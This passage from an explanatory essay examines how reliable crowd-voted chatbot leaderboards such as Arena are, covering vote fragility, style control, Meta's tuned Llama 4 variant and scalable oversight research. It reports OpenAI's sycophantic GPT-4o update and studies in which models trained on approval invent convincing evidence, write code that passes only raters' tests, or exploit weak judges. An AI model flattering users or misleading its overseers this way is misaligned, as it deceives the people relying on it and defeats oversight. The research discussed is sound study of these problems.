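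Votes from 2025 gave smaller multipliers than those from 2024 for versions (1.24) and sizes (1.15), and a slightly larger one for models from the same company (1.17). The estimates also depend on how one counts ties, which were more common between related models. Voters called a tie in 44% of battles between versions, compared with 35% between unrelated models. If a tie counts as half a win for each model, as it does on Arena, the 2024 multipliers shrink to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

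For unrelated models, direct results closely matched the predictions from shared opponents. Pooling is therefore reasonable for comparing, say, a Google model with an Anthropic model. It is less suitable for a company that wants to know how often people will prefer its new version to the old one. Bakshi and colleagues simulated that decision for 66 pairs of related models, using the multipliers they had estimated:

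| Decisive votes for the new model | Typical error if it faces other models | Typical error if it faces its older relative |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 percentage points | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

Collecting more votes that compare the two versions directly keeps reducing the error. Collecting more votes that compare either version with other models reduces the noise but leaves a bias of about 2.5 points, because the formula turns those votes into the wrong odds. Asking people to compare the two versions directly can remove that bias.

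The correction matters much less for the ranking, moving the average model by 2.2 rating points and no model by more than 8. It also can't explain the near-ties at the top of the text leaderboard, because k only enlarges existing gaps. With a multiplier of 1.26, a 7-point lead would be equivalent to a 9-point lead, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2, which have equal ratings, would still be tied.

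More one-off votes also can't reveal the lasting disagreements between voters that a single score hides. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* describes two imaginary populations whose pairwise votes are identical, so Bradley–Terry ranks six models in the same order for both. In one population, 40% of people dislike all top three models. Repeated votes from the same people could expose such a split, but Arena's early data had few of them. The January 2024 dataset contains 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, according to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026).

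### When two votes change the leader

Even a large collection of votes can leave first place undecided. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. In an older Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, a later preview from the same line.

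In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost unexpectedly to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Bradley–Terry gives a strong model a very high chance of beating opponents ranked that low, so losing to one lowers its rating more than losing to a close rival would.

The researchers chose these votes because they mattered most, and typical votes have far less influence. When they removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In the other eight datasets they tested, random removals of this size never changed the leader. Arena's ranks are also less fragile than the raw order, because models with overlapping intervals can share first place. Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 votes to change which models held the top rank.

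The share of votes one must remove to erase a lead depends on how close the contest is, not on how many people voted. Suppose a model has a 7-point lead after 26,000 head-to-head votes. It has about 520 more wins than its rival, so removing 520 of its wins, or 2% of all votes, would level the score. After 260,000 votes, it would take 5,200 removals, which is still 2%. The extra votes make it much less likely that the lead is due to luck, but they don't make it bigger. Removing two of 57,477 votes could reverse the order of the GPT-4 previews, which mainly shows that the two models were almost exactly level.

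MT-Bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 test questions, was much more stable. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the top model. They suggest that the expert judges and carefully designed questions may explain this stability. But the dataset has only six models, and the top one may have had a larger lead. Their basketball results support this explanation. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games, or 0.016%, was enough to swap the top two teams, even though basketball has no voters who could misjudge the result.

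### Choosing prompts instead of adding votes

If extra votes are expensive, Arena could try to collect them on prompts where each vote reveals more about which model is better. Whether this works depends on how the margin between two models varies across kinds of prompts, because the evidence in one vote is roughly proportional to the square of that margin.

Suppose visitors send ten equally common types of prompt. If the margin is 0.01 on every type, detecting the difference takes about 26,000 votes, whichever types they come from. If the margin is 0.10 on one type and zero on the other nine, the overall margin is still 0.01, but 263 votes on that one type are enough, and about 2,600 ordinary battles would supply them.

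Lee proved that when the difference is spread evenly, no way of redistributing votes does substantially better than sampling each type of prompt in proportion to how often people send it. The theorem is a worst-case guarantee. An evaluator who doesn't know where the difference lies risks missing it by neglecting any type of prompt.

Lee replayed existing votes to test whether redistribution would have helped in practice. The method used some votes to find the types with the largest margins, then assigned the rest to those types. On Arena's data, this did not improve detection on average and sometimes made it worse. On MT-Bench, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%, but most of the gain came from a few pairs.

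However, the Arena result depends on how Lee sorted the prompts. Almost every prompt was unique, so Lee had to use broad groups, such as languages, and each group probably mixed easy requests with hard ones. Arena's expert category sorts prompts by difficulty instead, and the gap between two models can be larger there. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were 5 points apart on general prompts and 105 apart on expert ones. By Lee's rule, detecting the 5-point gap takes about 51,000 head-to-head votes and detecting the 105-point gap takes about 120, but the expert votes only show which model is better on expert prompts.

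Lee also argues that curated questions give clearer results than whatever visitors ask. For pairs of models that appeared in both datasets, the typical variance in results between prompts was 0.066 on MT-Bench and 0.102 on Arena, about 1.5 times as high. Lee concludes that curation produces larger margins and therefore requires fewer votes.

The margins Lee reports do not support this. They are smaller on MT-Bench at all three points of the distribution:

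| Pair of models | Margin on Arena | Margin on MT-Bench | Votes needed, Arena | Votes needed, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close (10th percentile) | 0.082 | 0.047 | 395 | 1,175 |
| Fairly close (25th percentile) | 0.190 | 0.187 | 73 | 75 |
| Typical (median) | 0.321 | 0.285 | 26 | 32 |

Lee had only 34 Arena pairs and 15 MT-Bench pairs, too few to tell which dataset has the larger margins. In another of Lee's comparisons, with 100 votes for every pair, the typical lead was larger on MT-Bench (9.3 standard errors) than on Arena (6.1), but this comparison seems to cover a wider set of Arena pairs.

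The 1.5-fold figure also depends on treating the two datasets differently. Nearly every Arena prompt had just one vote for a given pair of models, so Lee's method couldn't measure disagreement between voters about the same answers and counted all of Arena's variation as differences between prompts. MT-Bench has several judgments per question, so Lee could attribute part of its variation, 0.015, to the judges. Adding that part back reduces the advantage to roughly 1.3-fold. These data don't establish that MT-Bench's questions reduce the number of votes needed, though well-chosen prompts can.

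### When a larger crowd is more surely wrong

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 why majorities can be more reliable than individuals. His jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those conditions, the majority's chance of being right increases as the group grows and approaches 100%.

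The same mathematics implies that if each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong, and the most accurate jury is a single voter.

The skeptics' formula for one vote gave an example of each kind. The more capable model, A, won 51.05% of decisive votes when style was neutral and 49.1% when B had slightly the better style. If a vote for A counts as correct, Condorcet's theorem gives these results:

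| Decisive votes | Chance that A has the majority, neutral style | Chance that A has the majority, B has the better style |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 58% | 43% |
| 1,001 | 75% | 29% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 4% |
| 100,001 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

In the last column, a small poll has a fair chance of putting the more capable model first by luck, but a large poll almost never does. With more votes, Arena's confidence interval would narrow around B's lead.

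Condorcet's assumption that voters are independent is also doubtful. Arena's visitors vote without seeing one another's choices, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, shared influences can make people err together even if they never communicate. If many visitors like confident answers with neat headings, thousands of them can choose the weaker model for that same reason.

Suppose style helps the more capable model in 70% of pairs, where it wins 53% of the votes, and hurts it in the other 30%, where it wins 49%. A single vote is then right 51.8% of the time on average. A huge crowd of independent voters with that accuracy would rank almost every pair correctly. But style sways all the voters on a given pair in the same direction, so even a huge crowd ranks only 70% of pairs correctly.

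Even a very weak correlation between votes limits what a large sample can achieve. If any two votes have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the winning share is:

√( (0.25/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

As the number of votes n grows, the standard error falls toward 0.5 × √ρ but never below it, where ρ is the correlation between votes. A correlation of just 0.0001 leaves a standard error of at least half a percentage point, so no number of votes could be enough to reliably detect a lead of less than about 11 rating points.

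Lee checked Arena's votes for correlation and found that allowing for it barely changed the standard errors. But the check only covered correlation between votes on the same prompt, and almost no prompt had more than one vote on the same pair of models. The check could not have detected a preference for headings or confidence that affects votes on every prompt.

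## How much of the remaining preference is style

Style can decide more votes even if voters care no more about it than before. An unchanged preference for longer or warmer answers matters little when one answer is clearly better in substance, but it can decide the vote when voters see no such difference. In the skeptics' formula, this effect raised style's share of the votes from 60% to 97%.

This can happen on Arena only if style's influence on votes stays roughly constant while the differences in substance that voters can see shrink. Arena has measured style's influence since 2024, when it first tried to remove that influence from its ratings.

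### Holding style equal

In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on the leaderboard, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked surprisingly low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) attributed these rankings partly to the length and formatting of the models' answers and introduced style control to adjust for both.

Style control starts by counting four features of each answer: its length in tokens (the pieces of words that language models process), its headers, its bold passages and its lists. For each feature, it then calculates a relative difference between the two answers:

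z = (count for A − count for B) / (count for A + count for B)

An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives a z of 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, although the longer answer has 20 extra tokens in both cases. LMSYS rescaled these values so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical difference between two answers in a battle. It then added them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

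log-odds that A beats B = rating difference + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each γ is the weight of one feature. LMSYS estimated the weights and the ratings together from the votes. It could separate the two because a model's answers vary in length and formatting. If a model beats the same opponent more often when its answer is the longer one, length gets a positive weight. The published ratings describe a battle in which every z is zero, so both answers have the same length and formatting.

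Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. This means an answer longer by one standard deviation has 28% better odds of winning, equivalent to about 43 rating points. Formatting looks unimportant partly because long answers contain more of it. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists rose to 0.111.

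The adjustment dropped GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from sixth to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from sixth to fourth.

Arena has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The 26-point gap between first and tenth place on the text leaderboard in November 2026 therefore presumably remains after that adjustment. If so, differences in length and formatting are unlikely to explain why the leading models are so close, though other features of style might.

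### A steady taste and a shrinking gap

Suppose the better model's answer is one standard deviation shorter than its rival's, which costs it 43 points. The cost is the same however large its advantage in substance, but the result is not:

| Lead from substance that voters can see | Lead after the cost of the shorter answer | Better model's share of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 57 points | 58% |
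| 43 points | 0 | 50% |
| 7 points | −36 points | 45% |

Arena's published weights suggest that voters' preference for longer answers stayed about the same. When LMArena recalculated the weights in April 2025 with some extra features, the weight for length was 0.238, close to the 0.249 of August 2024. In July 2025, LMArena released 140,000 conversations and reported that the weights had been "fairly stable" across votes from 17 April to 25 July.

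This supports the idea that voters had not come to care more about style, but it fits the skeptics' formula less well. In that formula, people turn to style only in battles where they notice no difference in substance. If those battles became more common, the average weight of style across all votes should have risen, by about half in the worked example. Either their share changed little in 2025, or people weigh style and substance together, as style control assumes. The 2025 votes also covered models of very different strengths, so a rise among only the best models might not have shown up.

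A French leaderboard offers a rough look at the best models separately. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, a site the French government runs on the same principle as Arena. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 13.5% better odds of winning in battles between top-tier models, and 20.3% better odds in battles between bottom-tier models. Headers mattered slightly more in the top tier, and lists didn't help at all. Voters on this site therefore didn't consistently favor formatting more when the models were strong.

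The most recent weights come from a small experiment in October 2026, in which ten AI agents each trained the same base model and people compared the results. Huang, Wang and colleagues estimated a weight for length of 0.17 in the first round of voting and 0.39 in the second. Both estimates have wide margins of error, which include Arena's 2024 figure. Lists had weights of 0.29 and 0.22, well above Arena's 0.031, but the crowd was different and the models were far weaker than today's leading models.

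Arena's own style weights for late 2026, calculated only from battles among the top ten, would be better evidence on the leading models. If they matched the 2024 weights, style's role would have grown only because voters can see less difference in substance between the models.

### Warm, neutral and harsh answers

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emojis and tone. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive.

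| Tone of the answer | Win rate against neutral answers | Weight, with length and formatting included | Weight, with length and formatting left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 64% | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 59% | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | 36% | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | 54% | −0.003 | 0.001 |

The win rates probably overstate the effect of a cheerful tone, because they also reflect everything else about the models that write cheerfully, including their ability and the length of their answers. After adjustment for these, a very positive tone had only about an eighth of the weight of length. Emojis had almost no weight of their own (−0.004), which counts against Surge AI's complaint that they sway voters. The adjustment still changed the ranking, lowering Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and raising Claude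 3.7 Sonnet.

Very negative answers did better than one might expect. Arena thinks this is because some visitors ask for harshness with prompts such as "Roast me". A polite answer to that request is worse, so tone is part of the substance in such cases.

LMArena's sample answers show the same overlap. The example of a negative tone scolds the user for the wording of a puzzle and then gets the puzzle wrong, giving a girl seven sisters instead of one. The example of a very negative tone correctly dismisses as nonsense a question about when Egypt was carried across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. Adjusting for tone treats both answers as having a style problem, though only the first has wrong content.

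### What style control leaves in and takes out

Style control can adjust only for features that someone has measured, so the effects of confidence, flattery and apparent expertise stay in the ratings. If two answers about cake pans have the same length and formatting but the wrong one sounds more certain, the adjustment does not offset that advantage.

Varied vocabulary is one such feature in Compar:IA's votes. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it by counting the different words in each 50-word stretch of an answer. An answer one standard deviation more varied had 16.8% better odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text and 8.3% for length in the same calculation. Arena's four features don't include vocabulary, and it isn't clear that they should, because varied wording may impress people or may simply come from discussing a topic precisely.

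The same doubt applies to the features that Arena does measure. LMSYS acknowledged that working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better. When such answers win, style control attributes part of the win to length and removes that part from the model's rating. A model that tends to write fuller answers because it is more capable would therefore lose points.

If style control mostly removed bias, the adjusted ratings should agree better with tests that have answer keys. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this for the 38 Compar:IA models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean identical order, was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language. Adjusting for formatting also lowered agreement with all six other capability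 tests they tried. Each drop was small enough to be due to chance, but there is no evidence that the adjustment brought the ranking closer to capability.

The full adjustment changed the ranking a great deal, moving 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the live site in July 2026, turning on style control took GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. This is a correction if GPT-5.3 is the stronger model, but the comparison with Epoch's index can't confirm that, because neither model was among the 38 compared. Style control also left Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in fourth place and moved the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th down to 27th.

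Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side. That seems right, because a large difference between them shows that a model's position depends on how it presents its answers, though not which position is the better guide to capability.

### Good charts against sound statistics

In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied which answer people choose when one is better presented and the other is more correct. On their site, users upload a dataset and describe what they want to know. Two AI agents each analyze the data and write a report, averaging 13 pages. The user votes for one report without knowing which model wrote which, and can give reasons.

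Over four months, 779 people cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first, 133 rating points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, so voters clearly distinguished the top two. Voters gave reasons for 1,751 of the votes, citing completeness in 61% of them, accuracy in 48% and better charts in 32%.

The researchers then tested how nine measurable features, such as running time and word count, related to these choices, controlling for which models were competing. A report with one standard deviation more figures had 68% higher odds of winning. The odds were 58% higher with more tables and 59% higher with a longer running time. Extra words and pages had no clear independent effect. People seem to have rewarded visible analysis rather than length, although a chart can show that an agent did some analysis even when that analysis is wrong.

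Three AI models also judged 500 of the comparisons. Each agreed with the human vote about two-thirds of the time. People chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of cases, and the AI judges did so in 56.7% on average.

In 37 comparisons, the AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct:

| Who chose | Chose the more correct report |
|---|---|
| Human voters | 15 of 37 (40.5%) |
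| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 25 of 37 (67.6%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 of 37 (78.4%) |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 29 of 37 (78.4%) |

One disagreement was over a survival analysis, which studies how long it takes for something to happen, such as a patient's death. The user chose the report by Claude Opus 4.6, which had better charts, while all three judges chose the one by GPT-5.6 Terra. Two judges explained that Terra's report properly handled cases in which the event had not yet happened when the data ended. It also didn't treat the failure to find a significant difference between groups as proof that they are the same.

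These 37 cases are weak evidence that people prefer good charts to correct statistics. Coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 22 about one time in three. The AI judges also decided which report was more correct, so their high scores partly reflect agreement with themselves. Sun and colleagues didn't have statisticians check the reports, and a user may know things about the data that a judge doesn't.

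Still, the human voters showed no sign of favoring the reports that all three judges considered sounder, even though nearly half of the votes on the site that came with an explanation cited accuracy. Statisticians could test this properly by checking for errors in a larger set of reports in which the weaker analysis has the better charts.

### An experimental Llama

AI developers can also shape a model to suit voters. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025, its launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, cited a leaderboard rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second. With style control it ranked fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

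The experimental version was not the model Meta had released for download. After users complained, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, which showed that it consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its policies to reinforce what it called "fair, reproducible evaluations" and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April.

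Style control moved the experimental version down three places, while the released version ranked 30 places lower. If the two were about equally capable, most of Meta's gain from tuning the model for voters came from things style control doesn't measure. The comparison is rough, because the versions may have differed in other ways and, as The Decoder pointed out, only a few points separated many models on the leaderboard.

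In a podcast interview that Willison quoted on 1 May, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version that "could be way at the top". He said the released version had no such tuning.

Meta had also tried many versions in private. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants from one company before it released a model that ranked second. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, quotes a version of the paper that names the company as Meta. Choosing the highest scorer among 27 versions favors whatever voters like, even if the company never trains a model on their votes. Arena replied that it publishes scores only for publicly released models, but Willison objected that a company could still test dozens of versions and release the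 highest scorer.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Favorable user tests can hide a problem that becomes obvious within days, as OpenAI found later the same month. On 24 April 2025, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

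OpenAI trains its models by scoring their responses in several ways and making high-scoring responses more likely. This update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together the changes had weakened its main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. It said the user ratings had probably made the problem worse because they can favor agreeable answers.

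Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and measured their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used the model. The results were good, as were those of most automated tests. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

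By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the rollout, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

OpenAI didn't publish the results of its user tests, so outsiders can't tell how strongly people preferred the update. But a single blind vote would easily miss the problem. One encouraging reply to a business idea may seem helpful, and the user may realize the praise is worthless only after the model has praised several bad ideas.

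Style control would not have removed the advantage either, because a flattering answer can have the same length and headings as an honest one. Adjusting for tone might account for enthusiasm, but not for a calm endorsement of a bad plan. OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and deciding that it could block a launch over problems with a model's behavior, even when users seem to like the model.

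### When style is part of quality

Supporters of crowd voting have good reason not to treat every effect of style as a mistake, because people have to read and use the answers they get. LMSYS observed that "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and someone who has just had bad news may want a kind tone.

Some of the evidence fits this defense. On Compar:IA, code blocks were associated with 13% better odds of winning on coding requests but 6% worse odds on writing requests, so voters seem to have liked them where they were useful. Extra length raised the odds by 45% among short answers but by only 6% among long ones, as one would expect if people wanted complete answers and cared little about length beyond that.

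In a more extreme example, the experiment by Huang, Wang and colleagues, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in the first round. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. The lowest-rated model, which an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had trained, typically gave answers of only 61 tokens, or a few sentences.

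Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three days to improve it. The DeepSeek agent's model went from a typical answer of 61 tokens to one of 508, and its style-controlled rating rose by 172 points relative to a model that hadn't changed. Its earlier answers had probably been too short to be useful, so the voters may well have been right to prefer the longer ones. Length wasn't the only way to please voters, however, since the model trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its typical answer from 519 tokens to 305 and remained level with the unchanged model.

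In the same experiment, the ten models' gains in votes had no clear relationship to their gains on benchmarks. Approval is therefore an incomplete guide to capability, because a model can become more pleasant to use without being able to solve harder problems.

Other results from Compar:IA fit the defense less well. Bold text raised the odds of winning by 30% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 7% when they had continued the conversation. If bold text made answers easier to use, it should have helped about equally in both cases. The effect of varied vocabulary, which people notice only by reading, hardly changed. Bold text may therefore influence first impressions most, although people who chose to continue may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

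Voting on style is reasonable when readers can judge the benefit themselves. They know whether a layout is clear to them or a tone suits them, and if both answers are equally correct, it makes sense to choose the clearer one. Even then, one ranking won't suit everyone, because tastes in style differ. That reasoning doesn't apply when voters take style as a sign of something they haven't checked, for example by trusting an analysis because its charts look professional.

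To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to change an answer's presentation while keeping its content the same, as Zilinskas and colleagues suggest. They could write a plain and a polished version of both the right and wrong answers about the cake pans. If people chose the right answer equally often whichever one was polished, its style would be harmless. If some switched to the wrong answer once it had headings and a confident tone, the share who switched would show how much style was keeping people from seeing the mistake.

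## Judging systems more capable than the judge

AI developers also use judgments like Arena's votes to train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their verdicts. Developers then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Overlooking a mistake in a vote makes the ranking less accurate, and overlooking it during training may lead the next model to make it more often.

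Arena's votes are now used both to rank models and to train them. In October 2026, Arena described training image models on 5 million of its votes combined with explicit scoring criteria, which lifted one model to second place on its live text-to-image leaderboard. The evidence for text models was weaker. In 2025, Singh and colleagues reported a gain from training on Arena data, but Arena pointed out in *Our response* that they had measured the gain on a fixed set of 500 questions, with an AI judge and no human votes.

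Ranking the best models by vote is a case of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising or grading AI systems on tasks that people can't judge reliably without help. This case is unusually hard because votes are quick, unpaid and unaided, and come from whoever happened to ask the question. An overseer at an AI company can take a day, run experiments, consult a specialist and use other AI models. Oversight of that kind could still succeed where crowd voting fails, but the failure would show which weaknesses in unaided judgment the extra time and tools have to make up for.

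### Training a model to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its errors harder to catch. It used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

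The researchers trained small models to score well on stand-ins for human judgment. For the passage questions, they tried two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on such arguments and one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

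People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which. The 35 raters of the passage questions had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The ten programming raters, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| What the training rewarded | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
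|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted verdicts on passage arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Predicted Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passing the two simplest program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. Raters checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become careless. When the trained models defended a wrong answer, they invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test the rater thought of. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the model's program before training.

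The programming result is also a reason to be cautious about votes on working software. People who run a program find only the faults their own tests expose, and a model can become good at passing the tests people tend to try.

### Was the experiment fair?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this experiment proves ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, as researchers have often claimed. They inspected the code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that the model lacked the information to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. Training under these conditions can teach a model to argue convincingly even though it has no way to learn to answer correctly.

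Chandna and colleagues then reran the version that used a reward model trained on general human preferences. They switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. It didn't fall while the reward rose, as it had in the original setup, so the missing text can't fully explain the original drop in accuracy.

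*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. That fairly describes many Arena voters, but it is a poor reason to hide most of the passage from the model that has to answer. Their own paper had not mentioned cutting the passage for that model or withholding it from the reward model.

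The critique removes much of the support for the claim that ordinary training has this effect. But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study, so they didn't overturn the original study's main measurement, that paid raters accepted far more wrong answers from models trained to seem right. They also accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that training on users' ratings has had this result in real products. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update fits that description.

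The corrected run is also reason for optimism because a reward learned from human preferences pushed the model toward correct answers once the reward model could detect what made them correct. Most of the remedies researchers propose are meant to help human judges see what makes an answer correct.

### Giving the judge an assistant

One approach is to let people question an AI model before they decide. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who discussed a hard question with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* and doubted that people had learned to examine the model's claims. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the gain could have come from people giving their own answer when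 they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which they told people that the model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people judged answers to specialist questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. Reading the arguments helped when GPT-4's answer was wrong but gave no advantage overall. In the second study, people researched the model's answers online, and half received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, after their research.

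An assisted judge has to do better than someone who accepts whatever the model says, and this gets harder as models improve. Suppose a model answers 75% of two-choice questions correctly. A judge who catches half of its errors gains 12.5 points of accuracy, but loses the whole gain if they also reject one in six of its correct answers. If the model is right 95% of the time, catching half of its errors gains only 2.5 points, and rejecting one in 38 correct answers cancels that.

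A more elaborate method is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. It depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones against an equally able opponent.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people without expertise in the subjects. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, so accuracy before the debate was low. For comparison, other judges questioned a single model that argued for one side,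 and that side was wrong half the time.

| What the human judges had | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with several judges' votes weighted and combined | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| A debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The first result matters more than its size suggests because it raises the judges' accuracy above 50%, the point at which Condorcet's theorem begins to favor larger groups. The combined votes did reach the highest accuracy, but the five human experiments averaged only about 100 judgments each, so all these figures are rough. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but their statistical test doesn't distinguish that gain from chance.

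Replacing the human judges with AI models gave mixed results. In one setup, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may be due to chance. A company therefore can't assume that a method that helps human judges will also help a cheap model that replaces them.

Even after a debate, individual people were wrong in more than four cases out of ten. Debate may also work less well as the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games. For a given gap in strength between the overseer and the system, debate succeeded more often than the other three, but all four succeeded less often as the system grew stronger. In one experiment that Carro and colleagues describe, debaters trained to win with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but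 also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Arena could add a step in which each model criticizes the other's answer before the vote, but this would help only visitors who read the criticism and think about it. In the cake pan battle, one answer had already explained why the two pans weren't the same size, and the visitor voted for the other answer.

### Replacing the voter with a model

AI models can also judge, and they read both answers in full. Arena has used automatic ratings since July 2026 to give new models a provisional score while votes accumulate. This becomes difficult when the new model is better than its judge.

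Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 80 right and 10 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. A disagrees with the judge only on the 10 questions that A gets right and the judge gets wrong, so the judge gives it 90. B disagrees on 15, so the judge gives it 85. The better model gets the lower grade because every answer the judge marks wrong is correct.

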